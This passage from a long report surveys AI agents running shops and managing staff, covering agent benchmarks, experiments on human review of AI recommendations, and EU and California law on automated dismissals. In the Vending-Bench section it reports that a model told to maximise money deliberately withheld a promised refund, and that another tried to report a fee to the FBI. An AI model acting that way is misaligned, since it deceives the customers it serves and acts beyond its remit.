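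The assumptions are crude. Mint writes that the worker "began arriving late almost every day", which suggests a punctual period at the start. The third late arrival would then have come after shift 4 but no later than shift 9. The third recorded late arrival could have come as late as shift 20, if all six recorded ones were at the end.

The 30-day limit also matters more than the simple calculation suggests, because part-time workers have fewer shifts in which to reach the threshold. Someone who works five shifts a week has about 21 in 30 days and, at Luna's rate of recording, would have five or six entries, comfortably above the threshold of three. Someone who works two shifts a week has about nine. Complete records of nine shifts would almost certainly include at least three late arrivals by this worker, but Luna's records would include that many only about 43% of the time. A manager who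 records a third of late arrivals may therefore catch a full-time worker and miss a part-time worker with the same habits.

### Simulated businesses

Well before it opened a shop, Andon Labs was studying agents that run businesses for long periods. In *Vending-Bench*, the company's founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), had models operate a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock by email, set prices and keep the machine filled. A run could use more than 20 million tokens (words and word fragments), but the agent's context window held only 30,000. Agents could keep notes and search them.

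None of these tasks is difficult. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about $2,218 in cash and stock at the end of its five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with, and every model failed in some runs. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and some got stuck in long loops of irrelevant activity. In one run the model treated its stock as delivered before it had arrived, failed to fill the machine, and eventually tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

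Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when a model's context window filled up and when the model failed, and they concluded that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. This is a good reason not to blame everything on the size of the window, and it fits Luna's search for the handbook, since the information was available all along. However, it doesn't show that memory limits are harmless. Once the window fills, it stays full, and a rule can drop out at any time afterwards, so a failure caused by losing that rule need not occur near the date the window first filled. The test also measures when an agent stops selling, and Luna kept selling throughout the period in which it failed to issue a warning.

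The successor, *Vending-Bench 2* (2025), runs for a simulated year and adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,478 on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $3,839 and GPT-5.1 with $1,473. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,018 in February 2026. The rules differ from those of the original test, so the two sets of scores can't be compared, but scores on the new version have risen substantially. An agent that kept losing track of its orders couldn't make that much money over a year.

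Real customers were harder for the agents to handle than simulated ones. In the summer of 2025, Andon Labs reported that none of its physical vending machines had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. The original simulation used a formula to decide what customers bought, whereas people in the offices constantly asked for discounts. If much of an agent's trouble comes from people who want something, a simulation without such people will overestimate how well the agent manages a shop, and the same should apply to managing staff.

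The newer simulation suggests that accommodation isn't permanent. When Andon Labs told Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, the model promised a customer a refund and then deliberately didn't pay it. That is a bad way to treat customers, but it shows that a recent Claude model can disappoint people when its instructions emphasise money strongly enough. Luna had also been told to make a profit, but its staff still found it lenient. This may be because of how strongly Andon Labs worded the goal, or because Luna's staff were real people who wrote to it every day.

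### Tests of memory and of written rules

Other researchers test memory and rule-following separately, which makes the results easier to interpret. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests chat assistants with 500 questions about long histories of earlier conversations. Some questions require a single fact, while others require the assistant to combine several conversations, for instance to count how often the user did something or to notice that a newer statement has replaced an older one. Commercial assistants and models with long context windows lost about 30% of their accuracy when they had to remember information across a long series of conversations. Counting late arrivals requires this kind of memory, but the test only measures answers to questions, so an assistant with a perfect score could still fail to raise the lateness with anyone.

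Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used *τ-bench* to test whether agents obey a written policy. The agent serves a simulated shop or airline customer, who may ask for something the policy forbids, such as a refund they aren't entitled to. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. In the shop version, it succeeded on all eight attempts at fewer than a quarter of the tasks, so the same request could easily get a different answer on another day. For a personnel rule, this inconsistency is almost as bad as a low score, because two workers with the same record may be treated differently.

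Newer models do much better. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model completed 86% of shop tasks and 70% of airline tasks in a revised version of the test. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, but the improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be only a matter of presentation. The remaining failures occurred even though the agent had the policy in its context window throughout. Keeping Luna's handbook there permanently would have prevented the rule from being lost, but a model of that generation might still have broken it fairly often.

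In both tests, somebody else starts the task. *PM-Bench* comes closer to a manager's situation because its timers don't coincide with the moments when something falls due, so the agent has to remember by itself. But besides acting on time, a manager has to send the warning to a person who would much prefer not to get it and who may reply with a good reason.

Newer models therefore do better when a test gives them the question or the rule, but there is much less evidence that they have become better at noticing a pattern without help. Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, a later model than any scored above, when it recorded "no issue" for the 91-minute delay. An accurate entry required only the worker's message and the shop's opening time.

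## Experiments on people who review an AI's recommendation

Employers that let an AI agent recommend personnel decisions usually rely on a human reviewer to catch the bad ones. In a University of Washington article (2025), researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. HR Dive reports another survey in which 91% of managers who use AI at work said they would override a layoff recommendation they disagreed with. But reviewers who trust the AI too readily may not disagree with its bad recommendations.

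### Choosing candidates alongside a biased AI

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran an experiment with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified men, two white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth lacked the qualifications. Participants chose once without help and then three times with recommendations from a simulated AI, which was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how often three real language models had favoured white candidates.

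Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate picked two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often most of the people picked for well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner, were white.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants who favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
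| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only about one time in ten. The researchers conclude in a piece for Brookings that people can't adequately identify and reduce such biases.

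That conclusion is fair for biases of this kind, but the experiment doesn't show that people approve obvious mistakes. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants needed some way to choose between them. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so following it never led to a worse hire. The harm appears only across many decisions, which makes it hard to notice for participants who each made four, and for a reviewer who approves an agent's recommendations one at a time.

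Questionnaire answers are better evidence that participants weren't simply using the AI to break ties. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI was severely biased against those candidates. Hiring experience made no clear difference, although the researchers treat this result as exploratory. A reviewer's scepticism and hiring experience may therefore be poor predictors of how independently they decide.

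The university's article also reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations. In the paper, this is only a trend, and none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. This evidence is too weak for an employer to rely on such a test to make its reviewers independent.

### Time, workload and what the reviewer sees first

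Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, distinguish it from anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. More time should help a reviewer who hasn't checked the attendance record, but may do little for one who reads every page with the agent's answer already in mind.

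The Washington study can't show how much extra time would help, because everyone had the same four minutes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites research from 2021 in which a high workload reduced oversight, and research from 2024 in which workers relied more on AI advice in harder tasks, where the advice was less accurate. If the same holds for personnel decisions, reviewers will check an agent's recommendations less when they are busy or the case is hard, even though the recommendations are less accurate in hard cases.

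Mitchell and colleagues also describe approval fatigue, in which users who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They argue that overseeing an agent gradually erodes the skills needed to oversee it, because people lose practice at tasks they no longer do themselves. Their position paper reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence on agents comes from software developers. In a shop with three employees, dismissals are too rare to cause approval fatigue, which is more likely to affect the approval of rotas and leave. The argument is much stronger for a large warehouse, where there might be hundreds of warnings a month.

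To counter anchoring, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. For a dismissal, the reviewer would first get the attendance record, the earlier warnings and the worker's explanation, write down what they would do, and only then open the recommendation. Research on courts fits this idea. *Man and machine* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants, who had evidently already made their own predictions about defendants, changed them in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. This figure probably understates the advice's influence, because participants who already agreed with the algorithm had nothing to change.

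Anchoring also happens when no AI is involved. Harvard Kennedy School, summarising research on performance reviews, warns that managers may lean towards employees' self-ratings if they see them before choosing their own. Hiding an AI's recommendation means the reviewer has to do most of the work again. That seems reasonable for a decision about someone's job, but probably not for a request to leave an hour early.

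Having to give reasons should also make reviewers think harder, and Mitchell and colleagues propose asking them questions such as what evidence would change their minds. However, a language model supplies plausible reasons along with its recommendation, and a busy reviewer can copy them. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 CVs and found that the models' decisions often did not match the reasons they gave. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) adds that the way a system presents its output can make unsupported reasons look authoritative. A reviewer's reason is therefore better evidence that they checked the recommendation if it mentions something they had to look up, such as the date of the employee's last warning.

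### Who feels responsible

Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes an experiment in which the stated author of a document affected how some managers checked it. Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues recruited 1,261 managers in human resources and finance and obtained 813 reliable responses. Participants had 20 minutes to check up to five documents that contained errors. All three groups received the same documents, but the researchers told one group that an unnamed AI tool had produced them, another that a colleague called Alex had, and the third that an AI team member called Alex-3 had.

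Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference. But among managers whose companies listed AI agents on their organisation charts, those who thought they were checking Alex-3's work found 16% fewer errors than those who thought they were checking a tool's. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the drop as 7 percentage points, which implies that detection fell from about 44% to 37% of the errors. The starting level is at least as worrying as the drop, because managers whose only task was to find errors missed more than half of them, though some may have run out of time.

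The subgroup result is fairly weak evidence. About 23% of the managers surveyed worked at such companies. If the same was true of the 813 reliable responses, roughly 190 people were split between three labels. These companies had also chosen to put AI on the chart, and tended to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI than the rest. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives the drop as 18% and doesn't mention the subgroup, so a reader could easily think the label affected everyone.

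In the same subgroup, managers who thought an AI employee had written the documents took less responsibility for errors and assigned more to the AI. They were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for an additional review. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described this to Fortune (2026) as people "passing the buck". These managers also checked the documents less well themselves, so if a second reviewer assumes the first was thorough, two reviews may provide less scrutiny than one. Luna has a name, a job title and staff, which may make the people who review its recommendations particularly inclined to hold it, rather than themselves, responsible for its mistakes.

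A manager may also want an agent to make an unpleasant decision for them. In a related study, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis and colleagues had participants instruct machines to perform tasks in which cheating paid. Participants asked for more cheating when they could set a broad goal than when they had to specify exactly what the machine should do. Machines were also far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

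The study applies only loosely to dismissals, because dismissing someone isn't dishonest in itself, and the participants wanted money, while a reluctant manager wants to avoid a painful conversation. It is most relevant to a manager who tells an agent to "sort out the staffing problem" and doesn't ask how, because the vague goal lets the manager get a result they wouldn't have ordered openly. The question about "the right fit" at Andon Market was similarly vague. But a manager who has to read and sign the recommendation can less easily pretend that someone else made the decision.

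### Rejecting an unwelcome rating

UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys with 242 experienced managers. Each rated a hypothetical employee and could use or ignore an algorithm's score for the employee's customer relationships. About 60% used the score when it was high, but only 42% did when it was low. Their reluctance to use low scores was associated with worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, rather than with any flaw they had found in the algorithm.

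Letting managers change the weights of different kinds of customer feedback raised the share willing to use a low score to 63%, but letting them adjust the final score didn't increase it. In the study's analysis, a feeling of understanding the algorithm explained the increase, and a sense of control did not. But a manager who can change the weights may also be able to make a low rating less severe, so greater use of the algorithm doesn't necessarily mean more accurate ratings. The percentages are also imprecise. With two kinds of score and three levels of control, an even split would put about 40 managers in each condition, giving a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way.

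This experiment suggests that reviewers mostly check the recommendations they dislike. A lenient recommendation spares them an awkward conversation, so they have little reason to question it. IZA's *AI as the evaluator* (2026) reports that language models, much like human supervisors, avoid the lowest ratings when the information about a worker is subjective, although they do better than people when they have objective data. When both the agent and its reviewer tend to be lenient, sign-off provides very little protection against a missed warning.

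The reverse can happen when the reviewer already wants someone gone, as the staff at Andon Labs apparently did. The reviewer then welcomes a harsh recommendation and has little reason to look for mistakes in it.

### When overruling makes decisions worse

The strongest evidence against letting managers freely overrule recommendations comes from hiring tests. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 service-sector firms where managers could make exceptions to a test's recommendations. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, where managers appeared to make more exceptions, the people they hired did worse on average. Roy and colleagues specify that these employees didn't stay as long. The managers had the advantage of meeting the applicants, but what they learned doesn't seem to have improved their choices.

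Part of this association may have another cause. A manager who urgently needs staff might make more exceptions and also offer worse shifts, which would make people leave sooner. Length of employment is also only one measure of a good hire. Still, managers made these decisions about real jobs, so the study is more relevant to an employer than most laboratory results.

It might seem to contradict the evidence on automation bias, since the managers' problem was that they trusted the test too little. The two fit together if one counts both of the mistakes a reviewer can make. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer overturns. Sign-off improves decisions only if

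(1 − *a*)*c* > *af*.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the agent's wrong recommendations and overturns 5% of the right ones. If the agent is right 70% of the time, the reviewer fixes 12 of every 100 decisions and spoils 3.5. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the same reviewer fixes 4 and spoils 4.5, so the employer would do slightly better without the review. As an agent improves, review can therefore start to do more harm than good, even if the reviewer performs as well as before.

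The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is wrong for dismissals. If a reviewer wrongly blocks a warning today, the employer can still issue it next week, but a worker who has lost their job may not get it back. A reviewer who blocks a few justified dismissals to prevent one unjustified dismissal may well be worth having. Luna's record also gives little reason to trust an agent like it as much as a good hiring test.

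Evidence from courts is more favourable to human judgement. *Man and machine* describes several studies in which people often overrode algorithmic recommendations, so professionals may not follow recommendations as closely as the Washington participants did. In one study, some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they used information it lacked and used it well. But extra information can also make judges' decisions worse. In another study, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether a judge would depart from the advice. An employer would want to know whether workers' characteristics similarly predict when its managers depart from an AI's advice, and which workers benefit when they do.

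### Choosing what a person should check

If reviewers have limited attention, it makes sense to direct it to the facts that the agent is most likely to get wrong. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out how to do this when a decision depends on several factors. The AI assesses all of them, and a person assesses only a few. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about a single factor *j* is

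*β*² × Var(*H*),

where *H* is the part of the human assessment that the AI's assessments don't predict, Var(*H*) is how much that part varies from case to case, and *β* is how strongly it affects the outcome.

The formula doesn't include the size of the gap between the AI's assessment and the person's. If an agent always rates lateness one grade less serious than a manager would, the employer can correct for that without asking anyone. If it rates every case "no issue", its assessments contain no information, and a person has to look at each case.

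In a dismissal for lateness, an agent connected to the time clock should count late arrivals accurately, so a person gains little by counting them again. The reviewer should spend their time checking for earlier warnings, preferably by asking the worker as well as the manager. An agent that has no access to offline conversations will report no earlier warnings for any worker, including those who have had several. Under progressive discipline, those warnings can determine whether the worker is warned again or dismissed.

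Tan and colleagues tested their method on up to 3,408 papers submitted to an AI conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and predicted each paper's average score. Human assessments of three aspects, combined with the AI's assessments of all ten, predicted the score almost as well as human assessments of all ten. The average errors differed by at most 0.013 points. Choosing the aspects on which the AI and the reviewers disagreed most worked substantially worse.

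These results are probably optimistic, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, because a language model extracted the human assessments from old reviews instead of asking reviewers directly. The method also needs many past decisions, which a small shop will never have. A big employer might have enough, but the formula would then identify the facts that best predict its managers' past decisions. If those managers treated some workers unfairly, the method would help reproduce their decisions at lower cost.

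### Whether workers find the decision fair

Workers may accept a decision more easily if they believe the machine is not biased against them. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026) notes that people tend to assume AI is unemotional and follows rules, and warns that organisations may therefore neglect to audit it. Reworked describes a study in which employees from underrepresented minorities put in more effort after a negative evaluation when the employer used AI instead of human managers, while white men put in less. This may be because people who expect prejudice from a human manager are more willing to believe criticism from a machine.

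How the AI is presented also matters. Cui and Yasseri (2026) had participants solve a puzzle in teams of three, after which a manager gave one of them a small bonus. Participants who didn't get the bonus reacted more negatively to the same decision when the manager was an AI presented as female. Luna and Mona both have women's names, so some of the hostility towards them may have little to do with their decisions. But losing a job is much worse than missing a small bonus, so people could react quite differently to a dismissal.

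Explanations seem to make people feel better treated. In *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), applicants scored an AI system that explained hiring decisions 40% higher on fairness than conventional methods. The system's developers ran the test, and participants compared the system with their earlier experiences, which for many probably meant rejections without explanation. A human recruiter who gave reasons might have scored just as well. An explanation can also make a wrong decision feel fair, which gives the worker less reason to challenge it.

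An appeal can change the decision itself if the person who hears it can learn something new and has the authority to act on it. The wrongful deactivations in the Texas survey suggest that a second look can correct many errors. HKUST (2025) surveyed 400 delivery riders in Shenzhen and Linyi, China. Half worked under an algorithm that could fine, suspend and dismiss them without human involvement. The other half also had human managers who checked in daily, adjusted unfair assignments and helped riders challenge penalties. Even a large difference in trust between the two groups wouldn't show how much the appeals contributed, because riders may value the daily contact or the better assignments more.

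### A manager who knows the worker

In most of these experiments, the person reviewing the recommendation never meets the worker. The Washington participants reviewed fictional candidates and spent about a minute on each CV. A shop manager who has worked with someone for six months knows whether they usually tell the truth about delayed trains, and may know that their child has been ill since March. This knowledge should help the manager notice when an agent has misread the record. But a manager who knows the worker can also protect a friend or get rid of someone they dislike.

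The managers in the Australian experiment were reluctant to give a low rating to a hypothetical employee. They would probably be more reluctant with a real one whom they had to face the next morning. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied real hiring decisions, but a hiring manager usually knows an applicant only from the application and an interview. Their finding is therefore a good reason to distrust first impressions, but a weaker reason to distrust a manager's judgement of somebody they see every day.

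Laboratory participants also get a recommendation whether they want one or not. Recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency described in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), decide for each job whether to look at the AI's suggestions, partly according to how hard they expect the job to be to fill. A manager with the same choice might ignore the agent in easy cases and consult it when a dismissal looks difficult. An experiment that shows everyone the same recommendation can't measure how often managers would do this, or how closely they would follow advice they had sought out.

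## What the law requires when an AI takes part in a dismissal

Most laws that address automated dismissals require a person to take part in the decision. That person's duties vary widely between laws, and some of the strictest rules don't apply yet. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who must follow it | In force? | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Almost any organisation that handles personal data in the EU | Yes, since 2018 | Take a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies |
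| AI Act, high-risk rules | Makers and users of AI for work-related decisions in the EU | From 2 December 2027 | Oversee the system, with the authority to override it |
| Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms in the EU | Only where a state has adopted national rules | Take the decision |
| California's SB 947 | Employers in California | From 1 July 2027 | Corroborate the AI's output, if the employer relied primarily on it |
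| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Employers in Illinois | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Nothing specific, but the employer must tell workers that it uses AI |

None of these rules required Andon Labs to involve anyone when it dismissed the worker in San Francisco in July 2026. But European law applies to its café in Stockholm, so it makes sense to consider how that law would have applied to the same dismissal there.

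### Decisions without a person in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a job clearly qualifies. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis at work, because a worker may be afraid to refuse. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

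Whether Article 22 applies then depends on the word "solely". If one click by a manager counted as human involvement, any employer could avoid the article by having someone click to approve each decision. European data protection authorities ruled this out in guidelines adopted in 2018. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

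In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it. By analogy, an AI agent's recommendation to dismiss someone could itself count as an automated decision if managers nearly always follow it.

### What the reviewers at Uber had done

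The best-known rulings on this question in working life come from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which decided several cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola on 4 April 2023. In one, Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers from Britain and Portugal whom it accused of fraud. Uber argued that Article 22 didn't apply because people had made the decisions. Its software flagged suspicious activity, staff on a risk team in Kraków investigated, and two of them had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

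The appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown its staff's involvement in the decisions to be much more than a symbolic act. Uber hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and the drivers had received standard messages and had no chance to talk to the people deciding about them.

Under the ruling, Uber had to prove that its reviewers did real work on these drivers' cases. Describing the procedure was not enough, even though requiring two reviewers to agree sounds like a stronger safeguard than most employers have. An employer that wants to rely on human review therefore needs a record of what the reviewer looked at, and preferably of a conversation with the worker.

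In the Ola case, the court applied Article 22 to fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles that Ola's software used to allocate rides. Each of these decisions is much smaller than a dismissal, but a driver who keeps getting worse rides can lose a large part of their income without anyone deactivating their account. The same could happen to a café worker if an AI agent keeps giving them fewer shifts.

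A dismissal like the one at Andon Market would probably not violate Article 22. The staff at Andon Labs had the authority to reject Luna's recommendation, and they knew the case well because they had apparently spoken to the worker about the lateness several times. If anything, they were too involved, since one of them had hinted at the answer before Luna gave it. Article 22 offers little protection against that because it targets decisions with too little human influence. The worker could still object under other GDPR rules, for instance if the record of earlier warnings was inaccurate.

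Hiring at the Stockholm café is more doubtful legally. Mona ran the whole process, so it presumably rejected applicants too. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. Andon Labs could argue that automated selection was necessary for entering into a contract, but that is hard to defend when a person could easily have read the applications for a café with a handful of staff. No court has ruled on this.

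### The AI Act, postponed to December 2027

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It has no separate category for agents, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include recruitment, decisions on promotion or termination, and monitoring or evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. An agent that manages a café's staff does most of these things.

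The Act divides duties between a system's provider, who develops it and puts it into use under its own name, and its deployer, who uses it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, summarise the provider's duties as managing risks, controlling data quality, writing technical documentation, keeping records, informing deployers, building in human oversight, and making the system accurate and secure. The company behind the underlying language model has separate duties. Andon Labs builds its agents and uses them to run its own businesses, so it would probably be both provider and deployer.

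For an ordinary employer the deployer's duties matter more. Under Article 26, it must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them
- tell the affected workers and their representatives before it starts using the system at work

Article 14 requires the system to let its overseers understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Unusually for a statute, it also names automation bias as something they should remain aware of, but it does not require them to form their own view before seeing the system's output.

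None of this binds employers yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the new wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* applies the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review confirms that the postponement covers AI used in employment, which would otherwise have come under the rules on 2 August 2026. Some parts of the Act already apply, including the ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer may not use an agent with a camera to judge whether a barista looks bored.

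From December 2027, Andon Labs could still dismiss a late worker in Stockholm on an agent's recommendation, but it would have to do more before and after the dismissal. Under Article 86, the worker could ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision. An honest explanation in a case like Luna's would have to include two facts the worker could use: that the agent first proposed a verbal warning, and that it recommended dismissal after a member of staff asked whether the worker was the right fit.

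The logs that the Act requires wouldn't cover offline conversations, so an employer that relies on such conversations has to document them itself.

Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways nobody can trace. Luna looks like an example, because its handbook dropped out of its working context without anyone noticing, although Andon Labs could reply that its logs allowed it to reconstruct what had happened. Official guidance may settle which agents the argument applies to. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. But Nannini and colleagues found that the Commission's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

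An employer could also argue that its system is not high-risk. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those performing a narrow procedural task, though the amending regulation still requires providers to document why a system qualifies. A tool that only copies clock-ins into a table might qualify, but an agent that assesses a worker's reliability would not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people.

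### Platform workers: a rule that most states missed

The Platform Work Directive has the clearest rule on dismissal. According to its preamble on EUR-Lex, only a human should decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's contract or account, or make any other decision that is equally harmful. Unlike Article 22, the rule has no exception for consent or contractual necessity. It also protects people who are genuinely self-employed.

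Its other requirements are close to what the Amsterdam court found missing at Uber. Platforms need enough people to oversee their systems. These people should have competence, training and the right to override automated decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. A worker who loses an account should get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, can discuss them with a human contact, and can demand a review with a reasoned reply within two weeks. The right to an explanation also covers "the lack of a decision", so a courier could ask why nobody had acted on a complaint. That right would hardly have helped at Andon Market, where a worker had little reason to ask why no warning had come.

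The directive also bars a platform's software from processing data on workers' emotional state or their private conversations, and from using personal data to infer their health. A language-model agent could struggle to comply, because it has to read a late courier's message to judge the excuse, and the message may mention a panic attack or a row with a colleague.

A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, and most states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to adopt it. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted three states that had adopted it, namely Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Eight others, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a survey by the news site EUobserver, adds Lithuania, for a total of four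 by the deadline. It lists Sweden, Bulgaria and Czechia as having met parts of the directive.

Couriers in the other states still have some protection, because Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout the EU and some national laws already protect platform workers. But they can't normally sue a platform for breaking a directive that their government hasn't adopted. The European Commission can take governments to court for adopting a directive late, and Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for delays in adopting one on whistleblowers.

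The Stockholm café would almost certainly fall outside the directive in any case. The directive covers digital labour platforms, which provide a service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, at a customer's request, and organise people's work as an essential part of that service. A café that sells coffee over the counter doesn't meet that definition. This leaves an odd gap in protection, because a platform courier would have a right to a human decision, while a barista under an AI manager has to rely on Article 22, which has exceptions.

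### California's ban on AI-only dismissals

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, had presented it in his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) as the first law of its kind in the country. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027, almost a year after the worker left Andon Market.

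The law covers automated decision systems, which it defines as computational processes derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement. A recommendation from Luna fits this definition well. The definition excludes calculators and databases, so an employer that uses a simple points counter for lateness could argue that the law doesn't apply, even if the counter leads to dismissals more mechanically than a language model would.

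Employers may not rely solely on such a system for a disciplinary or termination decision. If they rely primarily on it, they must have a person corroborate the decision, and they may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which an AI reads the timecards and reports that a worker is chronically absent, but the personnel file shows that the worker is on protected leave. The employer then can't discipline the worker based on that output.

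The law lets a reviewer corroborate an agent's conclusion with the same data the system used, although TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that the reviewer must bring their own evidence. A reviewer can therefore check the conclusion against the agent's own log. This would catch a miscount, but not a log that was wrong from the start. The law lists personnel files, managers' evaluations and witness interviews as other possible sources, but doesn't require any of them. It also doesn't require the reviewer to speak to the worker.

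The employer must also give the worker a separate written notice, in plain language, when it announces the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output, name someone the worker can contact, and explain that retaliation is illegal. If the worker asks, the employer must provide a description of the worker's own data that the system used.

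If the law had been in force in July 2026, Andon Labs could probably have complied without changing the outcome. A reviewer could easily have confirmed the 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts from a time clock. The earlier formal conversations would have been harder to confirm, and a careful reviewer would have asked for notes or talked to whoever held those conversations.

Andon Labs might also have argued that the corroboration and notice rules didn't apply, because the law doesn't define "primarily". A company could claim that its staff had already decided and that the agent only agreed with them. A leading prompt would be good evidence for this claim, since the more a manager steers the agent, the easier it is to say that the manager decided. The argument would have been awkward for Andon Labs, which had publicly said that its AI made the decision.

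Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer, which must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. However, this provision is triggered by a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the law refers to discipline and termination. "Deactivation" seems to be left over from an earlier version that covered gig workers, and an employer's lawyer may well argue that the burden doesn't shift in an ordinary dismissal.

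### What the legislature took out

McNerney's first attempt, SB 7, passed in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom considered the restrictions too broad and objected to notices about "even the most innocuous tools". Newsom also wanted to first see how well the state privacy agency's upcoming rules worked.

SB 7 would have applied to almost every employment decision, including hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. It would also have covered independent contractors and required notice before an employer used a system. SB 947 covers only the discipline and termination of employees, and requires notice only afterwards. An agent could still reject every applicant or draw up every rota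 without human review under SB 947, provided it broke no other law.

SB 947 also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of their own data covering 12 months. The final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Workers might still try to recover penalties under a separate California statute that lets employees sue on the state's behalf for many labour violations, but no court has decided whether they can do so for violations of SB 947.

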